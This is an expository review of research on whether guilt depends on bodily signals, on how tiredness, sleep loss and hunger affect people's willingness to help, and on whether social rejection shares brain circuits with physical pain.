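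Chang and colleagues suggest that people may experience a preview of guilt as they decide, but brain scans cannot establish that this preview involves the body. *The Critical Role of the Right Dorsal and Ventral Anterior Insula* describes the right anterior insula as a region that may detect departures from social norms and that is important for picking out what matters in many kinds of task. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that their trustees might have been feeling the investor's disappointment, which would be empathy rather than guilt.

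A later experiment, *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, did more to separate guilt from sympathy. Participants met a partner and played a friendly game to create a bond. They then played rounds in which either they or, as they believed, the partner chose between a safe sum and a lottery for both of them. In the lottery, each player won or lost independently. Participants became less happy when the partner did badly, and the drop was larger when they had made the choice themselves. The partner's loss was the same in both cases, so sympathy alone cannot explain the difference. The effect appeared in 40 people tested outside a brain scanner and another 44 tested inside one, where it was associated with activity in the left anterior insula. However, participants rated their happiness rather than their guilt, so some of the drop could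 have been annoyance at having chosen badly.

Insula activity may also reflect guilt over breaking a moral rule rather than guilt over someone's suffering. *Do not play God* distinguishes the two and cites evidence that the insula responds selectively to the first. The paper suggests that this activity reflects self-reproach and self-loathing, since the insula also responds to disgust. If so, the part of guilt most closely tied to the body may have little to do with concern for another person.

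Stewart and colleagues recorded the heartbeat, breathing, sweating, swallowing and stomach rhythm of 108 adults during 40 short films chosen to cause guilt, four other emotions or no emotion. The participants had first answered questions about their habits and opinions. They then received feedback that was supposedly based on their answers but was the same for everyone. Before a film about starving children, for example, each participant read that they donated less than the average Canadian. The researchers could analyse the results of 95 people.

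The researchers had expected guilt to arouse the body. But participants sweated less during guilt than during amusement, disgust, pride or sadness, and no more than during neutral films. The stomach's rhythm was the only measure that differed between guilt and every other state. It was typically about 2.9 cycles a minute during guilt, 3.3 during neutral films, 2.7 during sadness and 2.6 during pride. Since the rhythm was slowest during pride, which is pleasant, a slower rhythm is hard to interpret as a sign of feeling bad. *How emotions are reflected in gastric myoelectrical activity* (Essel and Kosonogov, 2026) found that research on emotion and the stomach's rhythm is contradictory and has no standard method of analysis.

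Participants named guilt as their main emotion for only 24 per cent of the films meant to cause it. They also had no way to help the people in the films, which Stewart and colleagues suspect made them passive. The man with the missing bicycle can still look for it, so his body might respond more strongly.

Some evidence links children's guilt to their bodily responses. *The Physiological Correlates of Children's Emotions in Contexts of Moral Transgression* (2016) measured children's heart rates as they followed stories about wrongdoing and then said how they would feel. Guilt and similar emotions were more intense in children whose hearts slowed more during the story and sped up more afterwards. The slowing may reflect attention, and the speeding up may reflect arousal. But a child who already feels guiltier might pay closer attention and become more agitated, so the changes in heart rate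 need not cause the guilt.

The insula and superior temporal sulcus paper describes an experiment in which a partner received painful stimuli when participants made mistakes in a difficult visual task. Participants could take on some of the pain themselves, and they took more when only they had made a mistake than when both players had. Greater responsibility made them more willing to repair the harm, but the experiment couldn't show whether they would have done so without feeling anything. Testing that requires people who lack the feeling or the body's part in it.

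### Damasio's somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily signals help guide decisions like the one at the shop door. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, when an action turns out badly, the brain associates that kind of action with the bodily reaction that followed. When the person later considers doing something similar, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower, middle part of the front of the brain) helps bring the reaction back, so the person feels uneasy and hesitates even before working through the consequences. In Damasio's account, the body can change and the brain sense the change, or the brain can bypass the body and produce the activity that such a change would have caused. He called the second route an "as if" loop.

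Much of the evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run. Healthy people learn to avoid these, and begin to sweat slightly before reaching for them. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex typically do neither. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a similar pattern in moral dilemmas. Healthy people who sweated more in response to a dilemma were less willing to approve of harming one person to benefit many. Patients with this damage approved of it more often than other people did, and did not show the sweating response before approving.

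Critics of the hypothesis point out that people often know which decks are bad by the time they start avoiding them. They may sweat because they already know a choice is risky, rather than being guided by the sweating. The ultimatum game raises another difficulty. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that the patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. If they had simply lost their emotions, they should have accepted, since a small sum is better than none. The paper also notes that the games involved real money, whereas the dilemmas only asked what someone ought to do.

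Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, discuss an alternative account, in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps people choose by representing the value of different options on a common scale. Damage to this region would then make it harder to weigh a friend's disappointment against 20 euros, but might also make it harder to choose between two purchases. On this account, bodily signals need not have any special role.

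### Damage in adulthood and in infancy

Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino (2013), in *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, tested ten adults with ventromedial prefrontal damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the brain and ten healthy people. As trustees, those with ventromedial damage returned an average of €4.10, compared with €5.72 for healthy people, which is modest evidence of reduced guilt. Patients with damage elsewhere returned €4.97, which did not differ reliably from either figure, and the overall difference between the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

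When the patients with ventromedial damage played as investors, they sent more money to human partners than healthy people did (€5.8 against €3.9), but not reliably more to a computer that returned random amounts. Healthy people were more careful with humans than with the computer, apparently because they disliked the prospect of betrayal, while the patients treated both alike. So the damage may reduce several social emotions, not only guilt.

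Moretto and colleagues connect their findings with earlier research on six such patients, who gave away less money in economic games and were less trustworthy. Based on a model of their choices, the patients appeared insensitive to guilt, although they had normal expectations of what other people would do. In that model, however, "guilt" meant a dislike of having more than the other person, whereas in Chang and colleagues' formula it means a dislike of disappointing them. Chang and colleagues also predicted that damage to this region would make people worse at forming accurate expectations. A patient could correctly predict how others will behave but still underestimate what they expect of him, and he would then return too little even if his θ were normal.

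Adults with this damage can usually still state the rules they break. Moretto and colleagues' patients described their attitudes to trust and reciprocity much as other people did, and several earlier studies found that such patients' knowledge of social rules was intact. But Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, found that patients had trouble judging harmful intent, which matters most when somebody tries to hurt another person and fails. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* lists further problems, including difficulty recognising emotions in faces and voices. The damage therefore does much more than block a bodily signal.

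Damage early in life can have worse effects than damage in adulthood. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. One had a tumour removed at three months. He recovered very well and had only mild difficulties in his first years at school, but by age nine he lacked motivation and had limited contact with other people. Greene and Haidt (2002) report that, as adults, the two lied, stole and had neglected their children, without apparent remorse. Both did reasonably well on intelligence tests but, unlike people whose damage came in adulthood, they had poor knowledge of social and moral norms.

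Two patients cannot establish a general rule, and outcomes vary. In a later group of seven people with early prefrontal damage, five had a similar profile but one had no significant social or intellectual problems. But the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes a larger comparison in which the contrast with adult damage held up. People with early damage were more accepting of rule-breaking for selfish reasons, while those with adult damage rejected it as firmly as anyone else.

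This pattern suggests that people need the region to learn moral norms but can keep most of what they have learned without it. It is weaker evidence that they need bodily signals to learn them. The two patients had ordinary bodies and presumably felt hunger, pain and fear as children. They may have been unable to connect such feelings with what they had done to other people, or bad at learning from consequences of any kind.

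### When the body no longer responds

Pure autonomic failure offers a better test of whether the body matters, because it damages the nerves that produce bodily arousal but spares the prefrontal cortex. In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, patients with this condition did as well as healthy people on most of the tests, including the Iowa Gambling Task, the main source of evidence for somatic markers.

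| What is damaged | Iowa Gambling Task | Social knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in adulthood | Poor | Mostly intact |
| Prefrontal cortex, in infancy | Poor | Poor |
| Nerves that produce bodily arousal, from middle age | Normal | Normal on the tests used |

The patients with autonomic failure did not do badly at the gambling task, which suggests that people can anticipate a bad outcome without feedback from a racing heart or sweating hands. Patients with prefrontal damage therefore probably fail the task for some reason other than missing feedback. This undermines the claim that guilt needs such feedback in the moment, because that claim rests largely on people with prefrontal damage, who lack both bodily arousal and guilt.

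Defenders of somatic markers can reply that the brain simulates missing bodily responses through an "as if" loop, and the researchers who tested the patients suggest that the patients' brains may have continued to do this. This is plausible for people who fell ill in middle age. But if the simulation is good enough, guilt does not need the body at the moment of choice, even if the brain once needed the body to learn what to simulate. Invoking the loop also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because normal performance without bodily arousal would count as evidence for the loop, and poor performance would count as evidence that bodily signals are needed.

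The tests did not measure guilt or make anyone choose between money and a partner's trust. The patients' one deficit, in attributing emotions to others, was not specific to any emotion, and the researchers say this finding needs further validation. People with autonomic failure also report less emotional empathy, so they may feel guilt less intensely and still act on it. A more direct test would be to have them play the trust game and then ask them how guilty they would have felt about keeping the money.

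### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits, including callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse, that everyone has to some degree. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (Campos, Rocha and Barbosa, 2023) describes two ways of dividing these traits. The older model separates primary psychopathy (charm, callousness and shallow emotion) from secondary psychopathy (impulsive and antisocial behaviour). The newer model divides the traits into boldness, meanness and disinhibition.

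*Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* links these traits to a lower θ in a trust game. Its formula also multiplies the trustee's own payoff by 1 − θ, which changes the threshold. In the earlier example, each unit the trustee returned would reduce her weighted payoff by 1 − θ and her weighted guilt by θ, so she would return 20 if θ were above 0.5.

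People with strong psychopathic traits often understand other people's feelings without being moved by them. Campos and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that people with psychopathy could identify others' distress when asked to but had weaker automatic bodily responses to it. Their own survey of 515 adults showed that the pattern depends on the trait. Meaner people and people high in primary psychopathy scored lower on both cognitive empathy (understanding others' feelings) and affective empathy (sharing them). Bolder people scored lower on affective empathy but higher on cognitive empathy. People high in disinhibition or secondary psychopathy scored lower only on cognitive empathy.

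The survey gave little support to the idea that callous people are poor at sensing their bodies. Participants rated how much attention they paid to bodily sensations and how accurately they perceived them. Neither rating was related to any psychopathic trait once the researchers accounted for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. People with more alexithymia tended to score higher on every trait except boldness, on which they tended to score lower. So understanding a feeling may matter here, rather than detecting the sensations behind it. But people are not always good judges of how well they sense their bodies, and an online survey of the general public is weak evidence about severe psychopathy.

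A person with psychopathy is a poor model of a mind without a body, although both seem to understand others' suffering without feeling it. People with psychopathy get hungry, feel pain and want money and status, and they harm others when they pursue these things without guilt to restrain them. In the formula, they have a low θ but still care about their own payoff. A mind without bodily needs might have no θ at all but also have much less to gain from betraying anyone. The causes of psychopathy are also unclear. Daniel Tranel, a professor of neurology and psychology quoted by the University of Iowa, says that the brains of typical psychopaths look entirely normal on scans, unlike those of patients with prefrontal damage.

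### Could reason do the work of guilt?

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from cases like these. Jeanette Kennett argues, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, that moral conduct depends on caring about reasons. On her view, a moral person wants to do what is right and treats other people's interests as reasons to act. She compares psychopathy with autism. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel, yet are highly conscientious and work out explicit principles for how to treat people. People with psychopathy may read others well, but they are often careless about reasons of every kind, including reasons concerning their own future. Kennett attributes their moral failing to this carelessness and argues that a lack of empathy is not enough to explain it.

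A common reply to Kennett is that autistic people mostly have difficulty with cognitive empathy. Many are upset by another person's distress once they know about it, so they may have the feeling that she thinks morality doesn't require. Her account also needs to explain why a person cares about reasons, and that concern could itself be an emotion.

Jesse Prinz agrees with Kennett that morality does not require empathy. Someone can feel guilty about cheating on their taxes without imagining a victim, and empathy tends to favour people who are nearby or similar to us. But Prinz thinks morality does require emotion. In his view, to judge that an action is wrong is to be disposed to feel guilt, anger or disgust about it. He also holds that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body, which would make the body important to morality.

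Adults with prefrontal damage fit Prinz's view fairly well, since they can state the rules but seem less moved by them. Patients with autonomic failure fit it less well, unless a perception of the body that the brain has made up can still be accurate enough. Kennett's view has more trouble explaining people who suffered prefrontal damage in infancy, who had the intelligence to reason about right and wrong but mostly did not grow up to care about it.

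## How do tiredness and hunger change willingness to help?

There is fairly good evidence that people are less willing to help when they are short of sleep. The evidence is mixed for mental exhaustion and weak for hunger, although most of us assume that both make people less kind.

### The price of effort

Many kind acts cost no money but take effort, such as carrying a neighbour's shopping upstairs. In *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*, Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022) measured how much effort puts people off helping. In a task much like the one in the placebo study of helping, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle for two to ten credits. On half the trials, the credits for squeezing went to a stranger. Participants chose to squeeze 79 per cent of the time for themselves but only 54 per cent for the stranger. They also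 squeezed a little less hard for the stranger, though they reached the required force just as often.

A simple formula predicted most of their choices:

value = reward − K × effort².

K measures how much a person minds effort. The formula squares effort, so hard tasks deter people disproportionately more than easy ones. It worked best with a separate K for each beneficiary. The median K was 0.07 when people worked for themselves and 0.15 when they worked for the stranger.

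People don't always choose the option they value more, so the researchers converted values into probabilities. Since resting is always worth 1, the chance of helping is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value − 1))),

where a higher β means more consistent choices. Suppose that helping would earn a stranger 6 credits and take an effort of 4, and that β is 1. These numbers are illustrative:

| K for helping others | Value of helping | Chance of helping |
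|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 6 − 6.4 = −0.4 | 20% |

Helping is worth slightly more than resting at a K of 0.3 but much less at 0.4, so a small rise in K is enough to stop most of the helping. Someone with the median K of 0.15 would still prefer to help unless their K more than doubled, to just over 0.31. If tiredness raises K, it should therefore matter most for people who were already close to refusing.

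People are not always more reluctant to work for others than for themselves. *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* replaced the credits with painful electric shocks and found no credible difference between how often people worked to spare a stranger and to spare themselves. The reluctance may apply mostly to earning money for other people, but it also extends to mental effort. In *Deciding Who to Help*, Depow, Lin and Inzlicht (2021) found that people generally avoided thinking hard for a stranger, or even for a charity they cared about.

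### Does tiredness raise the price?

The best evidence that tiredness makes people less willing to exert effort comes from *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021). Thirty-six people first chose between resting and gripping a handle, knowing that they would have to carry out only one in ten of their choices. They accepted the better offers at least 95 per cent of the time. They then made 216 choices among those same offers and had to carry out every one. As the effort added up, they turned down more offers, especially the harder ones. The number of credits on offer continued to influence their choices about as much as before, which suggests that effort deterred them more, not that they had stopped caring about the credits.

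Two kinds of fatigue together explained their choices better than either did alone. One rose with each grip and fell during rests, while the other only rose. Both made people weigh effort more heavily, much as a higher K would. *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* reports a similar result for mental effort. More fatigued people, depressed or not, were more put off by difficult tasks but showed no sign of caring less about rewards.

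*A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022) reports a slightly different effect after a long day of mental work. For more than six hours, 24 people did demanding tasks, such as judging whether each letter on a screen matched the one three letters earlier, while another 16 did easy versions. Between tasks, both groups chose between small, easy rewards and €50 that required waiting, effort or a gamble. The group with the hard tasks increasingly avoided waiting and effort, but not gambling. They behaved as if every option that required waiting or effort carried a fixed extra penalty, while their K did not change reliably.

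A higher K would mainly discourage demanding favours, whereas a fixed penalty would make small favours less attractive too. Nobody has settled which applies to helping when people are tired. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* found that stressed people were less willing to work for someone else when little effort was required. That looks more like a fixed penalty, but stress and fatigue are different states.

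In both fatigue experiments, participants worked for themselves. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied giving in *Effort Expenditure Reduces Prosocial Decision‐Making*. Participants either tapped a key as fast as they could or did nothing, received 10 yuan, and then accepted or refused a proposal to give part of it to charity. They refused more often after tapping, particularly when the charity would have received at least 4 yuan. They may have been tired, but they may also have felt they had earned the money. Effort may also have changed how much they valued the rewards. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, people who had exerted effort valued rewards for themselves more and rewards for others less. In the formula, that would reduce the reward from helping and leave K unchanged.

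### Why effort becomes more costly

One explanation is that hard thinking leaves something harmful behind in the brain. Wiehler and colleagues propose that glutamate, a chemical brain cells use to signal to one another, builds up in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the front of the brain needed for controlled thinking. The brain would then make that region harder to use until it could clear the excess. The researchers doubt the older idea that hard thinking uses up a general fuel such as blood sugar, because the brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental work and a shortage of fuel should affect vision as much as self-control.

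By the end of the day, the group with the hard tasks did have more glutamate there than the group with the easy tasks, and the visual cortex showed no such difference. But the difference arose mainly because glutamate had fallen in the easy-task group, which the researchers had not expected. A measure of how freely glutamate and a related chemical moved through the tissue fitted the theory better. It rose only in the hard-task group, and people with a larger rise shifted further towards easy options (a correlation of 0.43). The researchers acknowledge this does not show that glutamate causes fatigue. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* linked willingness to make an effort to moderate levels of glutamate in a neighbouring part of the frontal cortex, and reluctance to higher levels of lactate and aspartate. The chemistry is therefore probably more complicated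 than one substance building up.

Kurzban and Myers, in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, propose that the feeling of effort reflects what a person gives up by concentrating on one task, which is whatever else their mind could be doing, including daydreaming. This explanation doesn't require anything to run out or build up. According to *Feeling the force*, it predicts that people will withdraw effort from a long task with a fixed reward, because carrying on becomes less and less worthwhile. This would explain why a bigger payment can improve the performance of someone who seems exhausted. Wiehler and colleagues object that a brain could switch to something better without feeling tired. They also point to burnout and depression, in which fatigue keeps people from activities they might enjoy.

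*Allostatic Self-efficacy* (Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues, 2016) proposes that fatigue is the brain's belief that it is failing to regulate the body. The brain forms this belief when signals from the body keep differing from its predictions, whatever it does. Resting may be a sensible first response, as it is during an infection, but if the problem continues, the belief may grow into a general sense of helplessness and lead to depression. In *Understanding the mechanisms of fatigue in multiple sclerosis*, patients with better insight into how well they tracked their own heartbeats were less likely to have severe mental fatigue, but their tracking accuracy was not reliably related to it. This gives the theory limited support, because judging one's skill at a heartbeat task is very different from believing that one's body is out of control.

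These explanations may apply to different kinds of fatigue. Stephan and colleagues mainly address lasting fatigue in illness, while Wiehler and colleagues address fatigue from a day's work. *When do we experience effort?* notes that effort could signal energy use, damage to the body or missed opportunities. Only Stephan and colleagues' account requires interoception. A build-up of glutamate requires living brain tissue but no signals from the organs, and missed opportunities would matter to anything with limited capacity and several uses for it.

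### A night without sleep

Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022) studied how sleep loss affects helping in three ways in *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*. In one, 23 people in a laboratory answered questions about whether they would help in various situations, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a night without sleep. Their average score fell from 3.88 to 3.59 after the sleepless night, and 78 per cent became less willing to help. The drop was similar for strangers and for people they knew.

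Changes in mood or in willingness to make an effort did not explain the drop, which counts against the idea that tiredness works only by raising K. Brain regions used to think about others' minds also responded less after the sleepless night, and the people with the largest reductions tended to lose the most willingness to help (a correlation of 0.42, with p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). A sleepless person may therefore be worse at noticing or thinking about what someone needs, as well as more reluctant to get up and provide it.

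The second study followed 136 people over four days of ordinary life. After nights when they slept less soundly than usual, they were less willing to help the next day. How long they had slept made no reliable difference.

The third study examined more than three million donations made through an American website between 2001 and 2016. In the week when clocks went forward and people had an hour less to sleep, donation amounts were about 10 per cent lower than in the surrounding weeks. They did not fall reliably when the clocks went back in autumn, or in Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks. However, the estimate for those two states was imprecise, so a drop as large as the one elsewhere remains possible.

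Each study makes up for some weakness in the others. The first was a true experiment but measured only what people said they would do. The third measured actual giving but not sleep. Its explanation, a lost hour of sleep, fits poorly with the second study, in which sleep length did not matter. *The new science of sleep* describes other evidence that losing an hour reduces volunteering, petition signing and voting. Poor sleep probably makes people somewhat less helpful, but the size of the effect in face-to-face situations is unclear.

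### Worn-out self-control

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. If kindness often means resisting a selfish impulse, depleted people should be less kind. Many short experiments appeared to support the idea, but later replication attempts, including a large study across many laboratories, failed to find solid evidence for it.

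Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, suspected that the usual ten minutes or so of self-control tasks was too short. They gave people about 45 minutes of tasks that either did or did not require self-control, then had them play economic games for real money. In one game, two players each decide whether to behave peacefully or try to seize a resource. Among the first 44 participants, 86 per cent of the control group chose peace, compared with 41 per cent of the self-control group. The difference appeared again in a second group of 403. The researchers also recorded brain activity in the first group and found that slow waves like those of deep sleep had increased at the front of the brain after the self-control tasks.

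In the larger group, tired participants were also less likely to punish people who had not contributed to a shared pot, and more likely to punish another player at random. But they were no less generous when dividing money with someone, and they contributed as much to the shared pot. Those amounts should have fallen if tired participants had lost a general restraint on selfishness. The experiment is better evidence that long self-control makes people more aggressive in a conflict than that it makes them less giving. It also doesn't restore confidence in the earlier experiments, because it used a much longer task.

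### An empty stomach

A drive makes whatever satisfies it more rewarding, so a hungry person should be particularly reluctant to give away food. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies, with 795 participants, that tested whether hunger makes people less generous. In two of them, everyone fasted overnight and half then ate. This changed their hunger and blood sugar as intended but did not reliably change their generosity. In one game that required two players to trust each other, 97 per cent of the hungry participants cooperated, compared with 81 per cent of those who had eaten, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

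In the largest study, researchers approached 363 people outside a cafeteria before or after lunch. Average hunger was 7.7 before lunch and 1.8 after, but the two groups scored almost identically on a measure of how much they valued other people's outcomes. Hunger had no significant effect on sharing even when people divided food. Across all four studies, hungry people were very slightly less generous (0.11 standard deviations) when the other person could not respond, and hunger had no reliable effect when the outcome depended on both people's choices.

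In a fifth study, people strongly expected hunger to reduce kindness, so the common belief seems much stronger than the effect. Earlier experiments had conflicting results, and *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* found that very hungry and very full people both rejected more unfair offers than people in between. These studies all concern people who have missed a meal and know they will eat soon, so they are poor evidence about famine.

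### When caring is the effort

Understanding and sharing someone's feelings can take effort. In 2019, the psychologist Daryl Cameron and his colleagues repeatedly let people choose between describing a person in a photograph and trying to feel what that person felt. People tended to avoid empathy, and those who found it more effortful avoided it more. When the researchers led participants to believe that they were good at empathy, the avoidance disappeared. Cameron later studied compassion, which is close to empathic concern, with Julian Scheffer and Michael Inzlicht. Bohn's *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* reports that people often avoid compassion too when it seems to take a lot of effort.

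This may help to explain compassion fatigue, the exhaustion and emotional withdrawal that can affect nurses, carers and others who spend a long time with people in distress. Some researchers think that sharing others' suffering exhausts people, and that concern without shared distress is easier to sustain. Their view is less certain because people have been found to avoid compassion too. Carers also lose sleep and work long hours, so their withdrawal may not come from empathy alone. Someone who has stopped feeling for a patient may still change the dressing properly, out of duty or habit.

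### Does tiredness protect anyone?

Tiredness could also protect people from overcommitting. A person who never tired might promise help to everyone and wear out their body trying to provide it. *Mood shapes the impact of reward on perceived fatigue from listening* describes a theory that fatigue is a useful signal that a goal is no longer worth the effort. The gripping experiment indirectly supports this, because participants rested more as they tired and rest restored some of their willingness to work. It did not test whether people who heed their fatigue are better helpers over months or years.

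Tiredness might also slow down harmful projects, since cruel campaigns take work too. The formula gives some reason to expect this, because K applies to effort regardless of its purpose. But harm is sometimes the easier option. In the game where Ordali and colleagues observed aggression, seizing a resource took no more effort than sharing it, so there was no extra effort for fatigue to discourage.

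Finally, help may be a better sign of commitment when it is tiring. A friend who spends a Saturday carrying boxes has made a sacrifice that a casual acquaintance probably would not. The handle experiments support one premise of this argument, that people are reluctant to exert effort for strangers, but they did not measure whether recipients trust a tired helper more.

None of these benefits makes tiredness a source of kindness. In the formula, the wish to help has to come from the reward, which is how much a person values what happens to someone else. Empathy and guilt can raise that value or make refusing feel worse. Tiredness mostly makes effort a stronger deterrent, although sleep loss may also weaken people's attention to others. If K were zero, a person who cared about a stranger would help however hard the task was, but someone who placed no value on the stranger's welfare would still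 do nothing. A language model that never tires therefore lacks one limit on human kindness, even if its behaviour changes over a long conversation for other reasons. Lacking pain or guilt is different because those can be part of why a person helps at all.

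## Is the need for other people a bodily drive, and does it make people kinder?

Someone who felt no guilt and shared nobody's pain might still behave well because they wanted company and feared losing it. Researchers have tied this desire to the body in two ways. Some argue that rejection hurts because the brain processes it in the circuits for physical pain. Others argue that isolation makes people crave contact much as fasting makes them crave food. Either claim could be true without the other, and neither would show that lonely or rejected people are kind, because they want contact for themselves.

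### A game of catch

In Cyberball, a participant plays catch on a screen with two computer-controlled players, believing they are real people. After a while, the two stop throwing the participant the ball. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003), in *Does Rejection Hurt?*, scanned the brains of students playing the game (only 13 of them, according to Scientific American). Each student first watched the other two play, after being told that a technical fault kept them from joining in. They then played normally, and in the last round they received seven throws before the others left them out for about 45 more throws.

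The upper, or dorsal, part of the anterior cingulate cortex was more active during exclusion than during normal play, especially in students who later reported more distress (a correlation of 0.88). The anterior insula was also more active, but its activity was unrelated to distress. Since the dorsal cingulate also responds to the unpleasantness of physical pain, Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that exclusion and physical pain share a basis in the brain. They suggested that, because young mammals die if they lose their carers, the system that keeps them close may have built on an older pain system. When experimenters removed the cingulate, hamster mothers became worse at keeping their pups near, and squirrel monkeys stopped making the cry that reunites them with their group.

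A correlation of 0.88 among 13 people is probably an overestimate, because the researchers reported it for the spots in the brain where the relation was strongest. The dorsal cingulate was also more active when the students watched the game than when they played it. Eisenberger and colleagues interpreted this as an automatic response to anything that looks like exclusion, but the region may just be less active when people are busy playing.

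### Does rejection use the pain system?

Most later studies have not found the dorsal cingulate response. *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network* (Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng, 2021) combined 53 Cyberball studies, with 1,817 participants in total, and found no reliable activity in that region. Fewer than 15 per cent of the studies reported a peak of activity there. Exclusion did activate the rear of the right insula and parts of the default network, a set of regions people use when they remember their own past or think about other people's minds. An earlier meta-analysis by Rotge and colleagues found dorsal cingulate activity, but it searched only the anterior cingulate.

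Labek and Viviani (2024), in *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, repeated the Cyberball game with 26 people and found no effect in the dorsal cingulate, even by a lenient standard. The regions that did respond to exclusion were also active, though less so, when participants only watched. Much of the brain activity seen during Cyberball may therefore come from making sense of a social scene.

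Even when rejection and pain activate the same region, the activity may differ in detail. Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, recruited 60 people who felt intensely rejected after a recent break-up. Participants looked at photographs of their former partner or a close friend and, in separate trials, felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm. They rated the heat and the sight of their former partner about equally unpleasant. The researchers trained one pattern to recognise pain and another to recognise rejection, using the same kind of analysis that Krishnan and colleagues used for felt and seen pain. The table gives the percentage of people for whom each pattern made the right distinction:

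| | Heat or warmth | Former partner or friend |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for pain | 92% | 59% |
| Pattern for rejection | 59% | 80% |

Neither score of 59 per cent was reliably better than guessing. Within the dorsal cingulate and the anterior insula, the two patterns were unrelated. Forty of the participants had already provided the data for *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011), which argued that rejection activates even the regions that process the sensory side of pain. Researchers drew opposite conclusions from much the same scans, depending on whether they looked at which regions were active or at how activity varied within them.

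Eisenberger (2015) has defended the original finding against several objections. One is that Cyberball surprises people as well as rejecting them, and the dorsal cingulate responds to surprise. Kawamoto and colleagues tested this in *Is dorsal anterior cingulate cortex activation in response to social exclusion* by adding a round in which the other players threw the ball to participants more often than expected. The region became more active during exclusion but not during this unexpected attention. In another study, people learned which of their real speed-dating partners wanted to see them again. The region was more active when someone they liked had turned them down than when neither person was interested.

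Eisenberger also points out that damage to the dorsal cingulate makes pain less unpleasant but usually leaves people able to detect conflicts between competing responses. She compares the region to a smoke alarm, which needs both a detector and a bell. On this view, injury and rejection both depart from a desired state and set off the same distress.

These arguments are a fair answer to the objection about surprise. But the alarm theory is a weaker claim than the idea of a shared pain system, since the same alarm could respond to both physical pain and social exclusion without exclusion being a kind of physical pain. The theory also has to explain why so few Cyberball studies find the alarm response.

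### Painkillers for hurt feelings

If rejection uses the pain system, a painkiller should ease it. In *Acetaminophen Reduces Social Pain*, DeWall, MacDonald and colleagues (2010) gave 62 students either 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen or an inactive pill every day for three weeks. Each evening, the students reported how much their feelings had been hurt. Hurt feelings declined slightly in the acetaminophen group and did not change reliably in the other group. By the last day, the acetaminophen group scored 0.38 points lower. However, the difference between the two trends, which is the better test of the drug's effect, fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p was about 0.10).

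In a second experiment, 25 students took 2,000 milligrams of acetaminophen or a placebo daily for three weeks and then played Cyberball in a brain scanner. When excluded from the game, those on acetaminophen had less activity in the dorsal cingulate and anterior insula but reported just as much distress. This makes activity in those regions a doubtful measure of distress.

*Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses* describes an experiment in which people predicted whether others would like them and then found out. Unexpected rejection briefly slowed their hearts, and acetaminophen did not change this or the brain's electrical response to the feedback. But people in the control group gradually became less optimistic, while those on acetaminophen kept predicting acceptance. The paper suggests that rejection hurt them less, so they learned less from it, but the drug might equally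 have impaired their learning directly.

A systematic review, *Social pain*, states that every acetaminophen study it covered found a reduction in social pain. This is a generous reading, because it counts as support both DeWall and colleagues' result and an experiment in which optimism did not fall. Mischkowski and colleagues' results suggested that the drug may also dull feelings in general, although DeWall and colleagues found no change in students' own positive emotions.

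### A hunger for company

Social homeostasis is the idea that the brain regulates contact with others the way it regulates food and water intake. The brain detects a shortage of contact, makes the animal seek company, and ends the search once the animal has had enough. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found cells in mice that seem to do this.

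The researchers separated adult sister mice for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting, though this effect levelled off at about five days. An hour together was enough to make up for five days apart. In the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, one group of cells was active while a mouse was alone and became inactive when a companion arrived. A second group became active on reunion. Most cells in the second group inhibit other cells, and some connect directly to the first group, so they can stop the search for company.

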